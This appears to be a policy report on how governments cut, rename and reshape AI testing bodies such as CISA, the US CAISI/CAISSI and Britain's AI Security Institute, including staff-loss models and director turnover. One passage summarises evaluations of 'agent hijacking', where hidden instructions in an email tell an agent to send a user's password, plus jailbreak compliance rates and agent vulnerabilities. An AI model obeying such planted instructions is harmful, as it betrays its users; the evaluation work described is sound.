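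The replacement took a long time. In fiscal year 2002, Congress began asking GAO to build up its technology assessment, and GAO produced 16 assessments between then and 2019, about one a year. The old office had averaged more than thirty documents a year, but many of those were background papers and workshop proceedings, so the counts are not strictly comparable. GAO created a dedicated office only in 2019, with 49 analysts and plans for 140.

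Reviving the original has proved harder still, even though its legal authority survives. Congress would have to fund it and appoint a new governing board and advisory council. The House of Representatives voted for $6 million in 2019, but the final act provided no funding. In April 2026, CSRL (2026), an advocacy group, quoted Representative Foster as still complaining that Congress was not "adequately prepared" for technical subjects such as AI.

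Both houses must agree to repeal a statute, but they must also agree each year to fund an office. One house could therefore close a legally established AI institute by refusing to fund it. This case also involved no president hostile to oversight. Congress defunded an advisory office that it had created to strengthen itself against the executive branch, so a scenario writer cannot assume that a strong legislature always protects expertise.

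### CISA and the Cyber Safety Review Board

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helped write the 2026 guidance on AI incidents, had much heavier staff losses than NIST. It helps protect federal networks, power grids and water systems from hackers. In April 2025, *Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA* (Temple-Raston and Smalley, 2025) reported a plan to remove about 1,300 people. By June, about 1,000 employees had left and around 2,200 remained, according to an employee who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive. That count excludes contractors, many of whom also left.

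Most of the employees who left did so voluntarily, at least formally. About 774 accepted buyouts, including early retirement, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Another round of layoffs hits cyber defense agency* (2025). The largest division, which watches federal networks for intruders, shrank from around 1,100 people to perhaps 850, while the team of field advisers who connect companies with federal help lost 41 percent of its staff, falling from about 164 to 97. More layoffs followed in October.

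| Agency | Reported plan | Reported loss | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | 497 people, February 2025 | 73 dismissed on 3 March 2025, with later departures uncounted | Axios |
| CISA | About 1,300 people, April 2025 | About 1,000 employees gone by June 2025, most through buyouts | Temple-Raston and Smalley; Cybersecurity Dive |

Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that CISA's chief AI officer left in 2025 and the agency never replaced her. When Anthropic first gave government agencies access to Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, CISA was not among them. An industry source said companies were finding it harder to know whom to share threat intelligence with. The staff cuts may not have caused all of this, since the White House had also sidelined the agency in its cyber policy. Trump associates CISA with a former director who vouched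 for the security of the 2020 election, according to a source familiar with his thinking.

If that source is right, the cuts at CISA had a political motive that those at NIST seem to have lacked. Only part of the loss can be called a purge, because the government was also offering buyouts elsewhere. CISA had added more than 2,200 people under Biden between July 2021 and January 2025, so a new government could reasonably have asked whether it needed them all. Some experts doubted that CISA was very effective even before the cuts. Its executive director, Bridget Bean, said in 2025 that it still had the right team for its mission.

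By the following spring, however, the administration wanted many of the posts back. In March 2026 the Department of Homeland Security approved 329 hires for critical jobs, and in June its secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Congress that he wanted about 600 more people and would probably need twelve months to rebuild CISA. Yet the administration's 2027 budget proposed eliminating nearly 900 posts, Cybersecurity Dive noted. Most of the 329 hires had still not started work more than five months after they were approved. In late August it was unclear whether any had started, and in September *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026) reported that about 250 people were due to join. They were waiting for security clearances, according to *CISA head says agency must change quickly* (Smalley, 2026).

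The government closed down a much smaller body in a day. Biden had set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021 to investigate major cyber incidents, much as air accident investigators study crashes. On 20 January 2025 the acting homeland security secretary, Benjamine Huffman, dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including the board's, according to TechTarget's *Former CSRB members largely silent on dismissal*. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that had broken into American telecommunications companies.

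A dismissed member told Axios (*Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*, 2025) that the board had needed a few years to work out how to run an investigation. Its review of Salt Typhoon was still at an early stage, but Moussouris, a former member, expected any successors to start from scratch even though they would have the interview notes. An incoming government may want its own advisers, but it could have waited to appoint them until the old members had finished the case. A Brookings analysis concluded that disbanding the board had derailed the investigation. A future board for AI accidents could also be disbanded during an investigation.

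### What studies of turnover have measured

These cases cannot show how many people would have left anyway. *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government* (Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2016) estimated how ordinary changes of president affect departures, using the records of 3.5 million civilian employees between 1988 and 2011. It excluded political appointees and the defence departments, and compared departures in the first year of a presidency with those in other years. It also adjusted for agency, occupation, age, length of service and local unemployment.

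Among the 7,000 or so top career managers, the exit rate rose from 7.7 to 9.3 percent in a president's first year, or about 110 extra departures. Exits rose further where an agency's mission clashed with the president's ideology, as the Environmental Protection Agency's might under a Republican. In the worst case, where a new president is ideologically distant from an agency and the White House gives it low priority, Bolton and colleagues estimate that 25.9 percent of its senior managers leave within three years, compared with 19.8 percent in the most favourable case.

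Below that level they found little effect, and some middle managers became slightly more likely to stay, perhaps because their bosses' jobs had opened up. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu matched personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations and found no political cycles in the civil service. The two results are largely compatible, because top managers make up less than 1 percent of the employees in the first study and would barely affect an average across the whole workforce.

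Some evidence also suggests that outside offers draw people away. Bolton and colleagues found that federal employees were generally less likely to quit where local unemployment was high. But better-educated employees left slightly less often than others, so the most qualified people do not necessarily leave first. AI specialists in 2026 have far better offers than a typical graduate in government had in 1995, and neither study isolates a group like them.

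Both studies mostly describe presidents who changed policy without trying to shrink the workforce quickly. About 6 percent of all employees in Bolton and colleagues' data left in a typical year, whereas CISA lost nearly a third of its staff in about five months. A scenario writer could use the studies to estimate departures after an ordinary transfer of power, but those estimates would be far too low for a deliberate campaign of cuts.

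The effect on the quality of the work is harder to measure, because voters often remove a governing party when services are already getting worse. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) avoids this problem by comparing Brazilian towns where the ruling party barely lost the election for mayor with towns where it barely won. Such towns should be alike on average, so later differences probably come from the change of party.

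Brazilian mayors have much influence over jobs in municipal schools. A year after the mayor's party changed, the replacement rate was 28 percentage points higher for head teachers and 11 points higher for teachers. Pupils' test scores were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower. At the top of that range, a pupil at the 50th percentile nationally would drop to about the 47th. The effect is about a third as large as the gains from some of the most successful education reforms, such as smaller classes. A 2023 replication, *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services*, reproduced the main results.

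Akhtari and colleagues found no such change at schools outside the mayor's control in the same towns, which makes a local recession or crime wave an unlikely cause. A lack of money was not the cause either, because the share of the budget spent on education rose for a while. The new head teachers had less experience and the new teachers less education, but this accounted for only part of the fall in scores. Staff also reported less training and less collaboration, so the disruption itself probably contributed to the fall.

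Teaching children is very different from testing AI models, and the Brazilian mayors were replacing staff, whereas NIST and CISA were losing them. *Political Turnover and Bureaucratic Disruption*, a companion paper by Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, found that the local bureaucracy grew when a new party took over. The Brazilian evidence is therefore most useful as a warning against judging an agency by its headcount. An AI institute could replace a third of its evaluators, keep the same number of staff, receive a larger budget, and still do worse work.

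### How long recovery takes

A simple model with invented figures shows how a short period of cuts can weaken an institute for years. Suppose a new government removes 18 of an institute's 60 employees. The institute then hires nobody for a year, while the remaining 42 employees leave at a continuous rate of 25 percent a year. This rate applies at every moment to whoever is still there, so the number leaving falls as the institute shrinks. After a year the institute has 42 × e^(−0.25) employees, or about 33.

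The government then changes its mind. The institute hires 12 people a year, and as confidence returns the exit rate falls to 10 percent. If *h* is the number of hires a year, *q* the exit rate and *S* the number of staff when hiring resumes, the number of staff after *t* years is:

*h*/*q* + (*S* − *h*/*q*) × e^(−*qt*)

The term *h*/*q* is the staff size at which hires and exits balance. Here it is 12/0.10, or 120, so the institute can get back to 60 employees, but that takes another 3.7 years. The institute hires 12 people a year but grows by fewer, because nearly four employees leave in the first year of rebuilding and nearly six in the last.

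| Hires a year | Size at which hires and exits balance | Time to grow from 33 to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | Never |
| 6 | 60 | Gets ever closer to 60 without reaching it |
| 8 | 80 | 8.6 years |
| 12 | 120 | 3.7 years |
| 20 | 200 | 1.8 years |
| 30 | 300 | 1.1 years |

Raising hiring from 8 people a year to 12 shortens the recovery by almost five years, while raising it from 20 to 30 shortens it by about eight months. The exit rate matters as much. If it stayed at 25 percent after hiring resumed, an institute that hired 12 people a year would level off at 48 staff and never recover. Keeping a staff of 60 would take 15 hires a year.

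The hiring freeze causes much of the damage. If the institute had started hiring immediately after the dismissals, with exits at 10 percent, it would have returned to 60 staff in 2.6 years. With the freeze, the whole episode takes 4.7 years. Over that time the institute loses about 71 person-years of work, more than its original staff would have done in a year.

The starting assumptions are pessimistic but not absurd. A loss of 18 out of 60 is 30 percent, a little less than CISA's. An exit rate of 25 percent is about four times the federal average in Bolton and colleagues' data, and a less frightened workforce would leave more slowly. If exits during the freeze were only 10 percent, the institute would shrink to a low of 38 people and need 3.1 years to recover. The model is optimistic in one respect, because new employees start work as soon as the institute hires them. CISA's recruits spent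 months waiting for clearances, and a new evaluator needs time to learn the job.

When the institute has recovered to 60 employees, only about 22 of them will have worked there before the cuts, assuming veterans and newcomers leave at equal rates. If the cuts come at the start of a four-year presidential term, the institute will still have only 55 employees when the next president takes office.

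## Changing the name and the mission

A government can also change an institute's work without changing its staff or budget. *Repurposing* means giving an existing body a different mission without new legislation. For example, a minister could tell the 60 people at an institute to stop testing hiring software for racial bias and start testing foreign chatbots for propaganda.

Governments often announce a new name and a new mission together, but the name can change alone or after the mission. The US centre's duties changed around the time AISI became CAISI, while the later change to CAISSI seems to have affected only its vocabulary.

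### The centre's duties before and after June 2025

Lutnick announced CAISI on 3 June 2025. In a statement listed on the Commerce Department's *AI Safety Institute* page, he promised a "pro-innovation, pro-science" centre. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, he complained of censorship and regulations "under the guise of national security" and said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The AI Safety Institute had no power to censor or regulate anyone, so it is unclear which limits he meant.

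The table below compares the institute's plans under Biden with the duties reported in 2025 by Nextgov, FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* and SSTI, a non-profit that follows science policy.

| Subject | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models for dangerous abilities | Yes | Yes, with a focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks |
| Voluntary agreements with developers | Yes | Yes |
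| Guidance and standards | Safety, security and testing | Mainly security |
| Labelling AI-generated content | Yes | Not listed |
| Algorithmic discrimination | Planned guidance for regulators | Not listed |
| Adversaries' AI systems | Not a separate duty | Abilities, hidden "backdoors" and foreign influence |
| Relations with other governments | Joint work with allies on safety | Opposing "burdensome" foreign rules on American technology |

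FedScoop concluded that the centre's main role was "more or less the same". That is accurate for the testing of dangerous abilities, which is what most scenario writers care about. An evaluator who was checking in May 2025 whether a model could help someone make a pathogen could have continued that work in July.

The largest loss was in work on how AI treats ordinary people. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, had made watermarking a priority in 2024 so that people could tell synthetic content from real. The new list included neither watermarking nor discrimination.

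The duty to resist foreign regulation is odd for a testing body. NIST has long promoted American interests in international standards, but testing a product is a different job from lobbying for its makers. If the centre found a serious weakness in an American model while European officials were deciding whether to restrict it, reporting the weakness would strengthen the case for a restriction the centre is supposed to oppose. Its staff might still report it, but they now have a reason to hesitate.

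Part of the institute's mission changed before its name did. In March 2025, when the institute was still called the AI Safety Institute, *Wired* reported that NIST had sent a new agreement to the institute's research partners. NIST had removed the earlier references to AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness, dropped work on labelling synthetic content, and asked the partners to give priority to reducing "ideological bias".

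The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI seventeen tasks, which NIST groups under headings such as measurement science, voluntary standards, security research and the analysis of global competition. One task was to examine Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, so the political slant of models became part of the centre's work in the same year that discrimination disappeared from its list.

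### Published work under the CAISI name

CAISI published its first large assessment of Chinese models on 30 September 2025. Its evaluators compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them, and the gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks. One of the American models also cost 35 percent less on average for similar performance.

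The evaluators also tested security. In "agent hijacking", an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while it works, such as an email telling it to send the user's password to a stranger. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on the American models. When the evaluators used a common jailbreaking technique, the DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The success rate of a well-known technique partly reflects whether the developer has tried to block it, so a less familiar attack might have produced a smaller gap.

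In another test, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. AISI's founding plans included nothing like this test, which followed directly from the Action Plan.

CAISI later assessed Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model from Moonshot AI, and then GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. These assessments are useful to a government that wants to discourage people from using Chinese AI, but that does not make them wrong. CAISI also reported that GLM-5.2 was harder to jailbreak than its Chinese rivals, a finding it would probably have left out if its purpose were propaganda.

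The centre continued to test American models but published less detail about them. In late 2024, AISI and its British counterpart released long joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In September 2025, NIST published a short post about two vulnerabilities CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a hijacking technique could have taken control of the systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, but the post gave outside researchers much less to check than the earlier reports had.

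NIST announced in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, but the centre had published only a handful. The total is therefore evidence of what the centre can do, but little evidence of what the public has learned. It also doesn't show how much effort went into each evaluation or which subjects the evaluations covered.

NIST also renamed the centre's research consortium in May 2026. The Commerce Department had launched the consortium in 2024 to support the AI Safety Institute, with more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations as members. Its five original working groups covered risk management for generative AI, synthetic content, capability evaluations, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and safety and security. The renamed consortium focuses on AI innovation and adoption, according to NIST, and its six task groups work on "different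 aspects of AI measurement science and evaluation". Its stated purpose has changed more than its technical work, since an engineer who measured the reliability of models in the old consortium could plausibly do the same in the new one.

### From artificial to super intelligence

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It requires the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) quotes the order as also requiring the branch not to "acknowledge" the old terms "in any applicable setting". Trump later called people who kept using the old term "the enemy".

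The order covers letters, websites, reports and other documents that are not laws. Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an alert from a Washington law firm, explains that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that an internal State Department cable applied the new term even to official titles but also preserved legal language and historical records.

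Agencies adopted the new term quickly but unevenly. By the next day, NIST's page on artificial intelligence, created in 2017, was titled *Super intelligence*. An Energy Department announcement of research awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science" still used the term "AI" in half of its 12 listed projects (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

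The order defines super intelligence using the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" in pursuit of goals that people have set for it. A program that recommends films therefore counts as super intelligence. AI developers, by contrast, usually use the word to mean a hypothetical intellect that surpasses people in nearly every field.

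This mismatch is awkward for an agency whose job is measurement. When the centre issued its guidance on incidents in "super intelligence training", a reader could reasonably have thought it applied only to machines smarter than any human. Jason Blazakis objects in *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) that the term also draws the government into a debate about whether such machines would bring utopia or disaster. That may be true of the president's speeches, but the term has not changed how anyone tests a model.

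The centre became CAISSI after the order, but its written duties appear unchanged. NIST's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)* opened with the duty to serve as industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government, and the CAISSI page opens the same way. The seventeen tasks also predate the new name. ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* reports that in December 2025 CAISI was seeking staff, guest researchers and non-profit partners to carry them out. NIST now says the tasks "remain relevant" and that leading companies still submit models voluntarily before release.

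CAISSI has published the sort of technical documents that CAISI might have issued, such as the incident guidance and the draft on measuring uplift, on which NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027. The centre's position changed in other ways during 2026. For instance, officials reportedly asked its staff to report to a White House office, but they could have done that whatever the centre was called.

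The order could still affect the centre's duties through Congress. It gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a legal definition of super intelligence and possible changes to existing laws (Dickey, 2026, *AI by any other name?*). Wiley Rein expects those changes to reach the statutes that authorise NIST's work on AI standards. If Congress replaced "artificial intelligence" in those statutes with a term that covered only the most powerful models, NIST might lose its clear authority to write standards for hiring software or medical devices. But Congress may not cooperate. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has said that from next year Congress will use "super intelligence" only for models near or past the threshold of real superintelligence.

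### Britain's change from safety to security

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute four months before Lutnick announced CAISI. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that it would become the AI Security Institute. Three days earlier, Britain and the United States had both declined to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris, so some observers saw the new name as a gesture towards Washington.

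Kyle said that the institute's work would not change. But his department announced that the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech", and gave it a new team, run jointly with the interior ministry, to study the use of AI in crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Bias had never been the institute's main subject, but it had done some work on it, including a test published in early 2024 of whether language models gave teenagers different career advice depending on their background.

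The renamed institute remained well funded and had more than 100 technical staff by the end of 2025. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for outside research on keeping advanced AI systems under human control, which is closer to what people usually mean by "AI safety" than to stopping criminals.

In December 2025 the institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on tests of more than 30 models over two years. It found that models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from roughly one time in ten at the start of 2024. The institute had also found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. The report also covered subjects that the word "security" does not obviously include, such as the use of chatbots for emotional support.

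That same month, researchers from the institute and several universities published a study in *Science* on political persuasion. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their statements less accurate. The institute had therefore kept much of its work on AI's social effects despite the new name. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) still calls it the AI Safety Institute and classes it as a body that evaluates models before release, which still describes its main work well.

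### What a new name costs and what it may save

Critics of the American renaming saw it as a political decision about which harms matter. Carvao (2025) argued that "language is never neutral" in AI governance. In his view, dropping "safety" marked a shift from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness.

The centre's written duties support part of Carvao's argument. Testing whether a chatbot understands nerve agents does not help a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring system. If the centre stops working on discrimination, other agencies and courts have fewer reliable methods for proving it. Carvao's claim about long-term risk is weaker, because the centre's duties still included testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and it continued to examine unreleased models. His claim about accountability looked doubtful while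 CAISI was publishing detailed assessments, but became more plausible in June 2026, when officials reportedly told the centre to stop.

Another, more sympathetic interpretation is that the new name kept a vulnerable body alive. In early 2025 the institute had no statute or permanent director to protect it, and its name was closely associated with Biden. Once Lutnick had announced a centre of his own, closing it would have meant abandoning his own policy rather than his predecessor's, and six months later the centre was recruiting.

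The strongest version of this argument doesn't fit the timing, because the dismissals at NIST came in March and a name announced in June cannot have protected the testers from them. Lutnick already thought well of NIST's AI scientists, and AI companies wanted a government testing partner, so the centre might well have survived as the AI Safety Institute, though perhaps with fewer tasks. Britain is an even weaker example, because its institute had a large budget and a supportive government before the change.

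Both accounts could be partly true. An official who had to give up work on discrimination to save biological testing might think the trade reasonable, but the next government would still have to decide whether to rebuild what she gave up. Her institute might also become reluctant to test anything its minister disliked, since it had survived by being useful to him.

### A test for repurposing

To find out whether an institute has been repurposed, a scenario writer can compare its written duties, its spending by topic and its published output before and after the change. Each of these can mislead alone. Officials can rewrite the duties without changing anyone's work, or keep a duty that nobody performs. Spending is better evidence of managers' priorities, but institutes seldom publish it by topic. Published output is easy to see, although it lags behind decisions by months and omits confidential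 work.

Where the spending figures do exist, a simple calculation shows how far the work has moved. If *aᵢ* is the share of the budget that went to topic *i* before the change and *bᵢ* the share afterwards, the shift is:

*D* = ½ × Σ |*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*|

The formula adds up the changes in every topic's share, ignoring plus and minus signs, and halves the total because each pound that one topic loses is a pound that another gains. Here is an invented institute with a constant budget:

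| Topic | Share before | Share after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 30% | 0% | 30 points |
| Labelling AI content | 20% | 5% | 15 points |
| Cyber risks | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| Biological and chemical risks | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| Foreign models | 0% | 25% | 25 points |

The changes add up to 90 points, so *D* is 45 percent. Almost half the money now pays for different work, even though the total budget has not changed.

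The writer then has to compare that figure with the changes an institute makes in a normal year, when it may move a tenth of its budget because the technology has changed. When models suddenly become much better at hacking, a sensible director spends more on cyber tests whatever the institute is called. Both the American and British institutes faced that situation in 2026. But better hacking would not explain why spending on discrimination in the example fell to zero.

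The same formula works for published reports, but it is unreliable when there are few of them. If an institute publishes four reports a year, a single report on a new subject changes a quarter of its output, so it is safer to use two or three years of reports than one.

An institute has most likely been repurposed when its duties, spending and output all shift in the same direction and don't shift back. If only the written duties change, the new mission may exist mainly on paper. If spending and output change but the written duties don't, managers have probably repurposed the institute quietly, which is harder for a legislature to notice.

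| Change | Written duties | Spending by topic | Published output | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI to CAISI, 2025 | Discrimination and content labelling out; foreign models and foreign rules in | No public breakdown | More on Chinese models, less detail on American ones | Partial repurposing |
| CAISI to CAISSI, 2026 | No change found | No public breakdown | Same kinds of technical guidance | New label |
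| British "Safety" to "Security", 2025 | Bias out, crime in | No full public breakdown | Cyber and safeguards, but also persuasion and emotional reliance | Modest narrowing |

All of these judgments are provisional because the spending figures are missing. If the US centre spent almost nothing on discrimination in 2024, removing discrimination from the list would have changed little in practice. A legislature could settle the question by requiring the centre to report its staff time by topic each year. It should ask for those figures even in years when the name stays the same, since NIST rewrote its partners' research agreement while "Safety" was still in the name.

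## Appointing and removing leaders

The director of an AI institute decides which models to test first, whom to hire and how bluntly to report bad results, and a new director can start changing all three in the first week.

American presidents have long used appointments to control agencies. After the 1972 elections, Richard Nixon replaced appointees with loyalists, placed others deep inside the bureaucracy and added layers of appointees above existing offices, as the political scientist David Lewis recounts in *Revisiting the Administrative Presidency* (2009). Ronald Reagan used similar methods at environmental and social welfare agencies, and also took advantage of vacancies that arose naturally.

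A minister who appoints a loyal director doesn't have to give awkward orders. Suppose the minister chooses a former campaign aide over someone who has run a testing laboratory for ten years. When a favoured company's model fails a test, the aide already knows what the minister would like the report to emphasise, so the minister doesn't need to send written instructions that a journalist could find.

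Removing a director affects the people who stay. If a minister dismisses a director a week after an unflattering report, the deputy who takes over may delay the next one or choose a less sensitive model to test. The minister's real reason hardly matters, because the deputy acts on what she believes it was. A clear public explanation, for example that the director falsified his expenses, limits the damage by showing honest colleagues that they have nothing to fear. Without one, they have to guess what to avoid.

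A government can also leave the post to an acting head. Piper and Lewis (2022), in *Do Vacancies Hurt Federal Agency Performance?*, explain why an acting head tends to be weaker than a permanent one. Acting agency heads in the first Trump administration lasted ten or eleven months on average, about half as long as Senate-confirmed heads. Career officials who fill in usually keep to the uncontroversial parts of existing work. Their staff hesitate to put much effort into plans that the next head may drop, and outside partners may prefer to wait. A company might put off negotiating a new access agreement with an AI institute until it knows who will lead the institute.

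### Burns, Fall and Raman

The US centre had all of these problems, or apparent versions of them, over a few months in 2026. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead it, and he lasted four days.

Accounts of what happened differ. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department selected Chris Fall while Burns was still being onboarded. An unnamed Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. Mitchell originally wrote that Burns would leave the centre, but a correction withdrew that claim. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*, the Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.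 The Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, reported that the director was hired and then fired within days.

The government removed a sitting director if Burns had started work, but withdrew an appointment if he was still completing paperwork. Withdrawing an appointment for political reasons is politicized selection, but only loosely a purge. The next candidate with a background at Anthropic would probably draw the same lesson in either case.

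Fall was a more conventional choice. He had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research and the White House science office, and then spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, a non-profit that does technology research. The Commerce Department praised his "scientific leadership" in its announcement.

Fall left his post as director of the Commerce Department's AI standards centre after three months. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported his resignation on 20 July, and the department confirmed it the same day. Johnson's *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* noted that the department did not explain the circumstances, and that Fall was leaving just as the White House had given the centre a larger role in judging new models.

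According to Axios' *Scoop*, an anonymous Commerce official said that the department had always intended Fall's appointment to be temporary, and that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. The April announcement had called Fall "the next Director" and mentioned no time limit. Raman joined NIST only on 30 June, so if the official was right, he began reviewing candidates almost as soon as he arrived and before Fall's resignation became public. That timing fits a planned handover, although a successor would normally be ready in that case.

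Fall also left six weeks after *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in the centre. None of these accounts connects the two, though the White House's actions could have given him a reason to leave. Without evidence that somebody forced him out for political reasons, his resignation should count as unexplained turnover rather than a purge.

He may never have had full control of the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by the news outlet The Information that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited two White House officials to co-manage it about six months before October. That would be around April, when the director's post was passing between Burns and Fall. A scenario writer who assumes the director is in charge could therefore be wrong even when the post is filled.

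Raman became the centre's acting director in July, three weeks after starting at NIST. ANSI's *Senate Confirms Arvind Raman as NIST Director* (2026) records that he had been dean of engineering at Purdue University and that NIST was his first job in the federal government. He now leads the centre while also running NIST, which works on quantum technology, manufacturing and biotechnology as well. In July the department expected to announce a permanent director "in the coming weeks". The Associated Press found the post still unfilled on 8 November, and no appointment had been made public by early December.

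| Person | On the record | From unnamed sources | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collin Burns | Commerce announced Fall as director in April | Officials dropped Burns during onboarding, or asked him to resign over his work at Anthropic | Whether anyone had considered that work before choosing him |
| Chris Fall | He resigned in July after three months | The post was always meant to be temporary | Why he left before a successor was ready |
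| Arvind Raman | He has been acting director since July | He was already reviewing candidates before Fall's exit became public | Why the promised appointment had not followed by early December |

### Loyalty, agreement and company ties

People who object to an appointment often fail to distinguish between a candidate's loyalty to a leader, her agreement with a policy, and her ties to a company she would oversee. These can lead a director to act differently when the policy changes. Suppose a president wants American models released quickly, then becomes alarmed and wants them held back for testing. A director who believed in quick release will argue with him, while one who is loyal to him will change course without complaint. A director who owns shares in an AI company may worry about the share price under both policies.

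The democratic argument for political control justifies choosing a director for her agreement with a policy much better than it justifies choosing her for loyalty to a person. A loyal director might soften a finding that embarrassed the president. Company ties are a different kind of problem because they could distort a director's judgment under any government.

The objection that Burns had ties to Anthropic is serious. His LinkedIn profile showed him working there from December 2024, and the US centre tests the company's unreleased models. Someone in that position might own shares in the company, have friends there or hope to go back, and so might treat it gently or be unduly harsh on its rivals. The usual remedies are to sell the shares and stand aside from decisions about the former employer. Standing aside would have been awkward for Burns because Anthropic is one of only five companies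 known to have testing agreements with the centre.

However, a government that refuses to appoint anyone who has recently worked for a company that builds the most advanced models will have few candidates who know how to test them, because much of that expertise is inside those companies.

Burns's job at Anthropic could also have counted against him as a sign of which side he was on. The company had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had declared it a "supply chain risk to national security". By June the government had imposed export controls that led Anthropic to take its models offline. A source told Axios that the company had failed to "appreciate the ideological differences" (*They screwed us*, 2026). Yet Mitchell mentions a report that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April, so parts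 of the government were still willing to work with the company.

From outside, a conflict-of-interest objection and a loyalty test would look much alike, because in both cases officials discover the candidate's old job, drop the candidate and say little. The speed of the decision doesn't distinguish them either, since even someone with strong conservative credentials can be dropped quickly. In April 2025 Trump planned to replace Gary Shapley as acting head of the tax agency three days after choosing him, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. Shapley was a hero to conservatives for accusing prosecutors of going slowly on Hunter Biden's taxes, and the reported trigger was a complaint from the Treasury secretary. The choice of Fall fits both explanations too, because a former Trump official from a non-profit would satisfy both an ethics lawyer and an official checking for loyalty.

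Better evidence would come from the government's own files and from how it treats other candidates:

| Evidence | If the concern was a conflict of interest | If it was a loyalty test |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from other AI companies | Officials apply the same standard to recent staff of OpenAI, Google or xAI | Officials object only to Anthropic |
| Ethics advice | A written opinion predates the removal | No opinion exists, or someone wrote it afterwards |
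| Remedies | Officials considered a sale of shares or a promise to stand aside | Nobody raised either |
| Questions to the candidate | Pay, shares and future job offers | Votes, donations and views of the president |
| Who decided | Ethics lawyers had a say | Political staff acted alone |

The evidence so far leans towards hostility to Anthropic as the motive for the removal. Burns had also worked for OpenAI, but the reported objection concerned only Anthropic, and according to the Post, the White House made the discovery. Neither point is decisive, because the OpenAI job was older and so raised a weaker conflict, and a White House official can sincerely worry about ethics. Officials may also have had both motives. An ethics opinion written before the removal would support the government's case more than any statement it issued now.

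### Ratings under appointees and career managers

Under George W. Bush, the White House budget office graded federal programmes from 0 to 100, using 25 to 30 yes-or-no questions. Results counted for half the grade, and the rest depended on the programme's purpose, planning and management. *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (Lewis, 2007) matched the grades of 614 programmes with the 245 officials who ran the bureaus responsible for them.

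Programmes under career managers averaged about 70, compared with 63.5 under Senate-confirmed appointees and 59 under political appointees within the senior executive service. Appointees run bigger and more expensive programmes, which could explain some of the gap, but their programmes still scored five or six points lower after Lewis adjusted for each programme's budget, type and the politics of its creation. Near the top of the table, that is the difference between the 90th and the 95th percentile.

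Experience seems to explain part of the difference in grades. Among the career managers, 71 percent had worked in the bureau before leading it, compared with 25 percent of the Senate-confirmed appointees. The career managers had also been in charge longer, for an average of 38 months compared with 20 for the appointees. Prior work in the bureau and longer tenure were both associated with higher grades, while the appointees' extra degrees and private-sector experience made no measurable difference.

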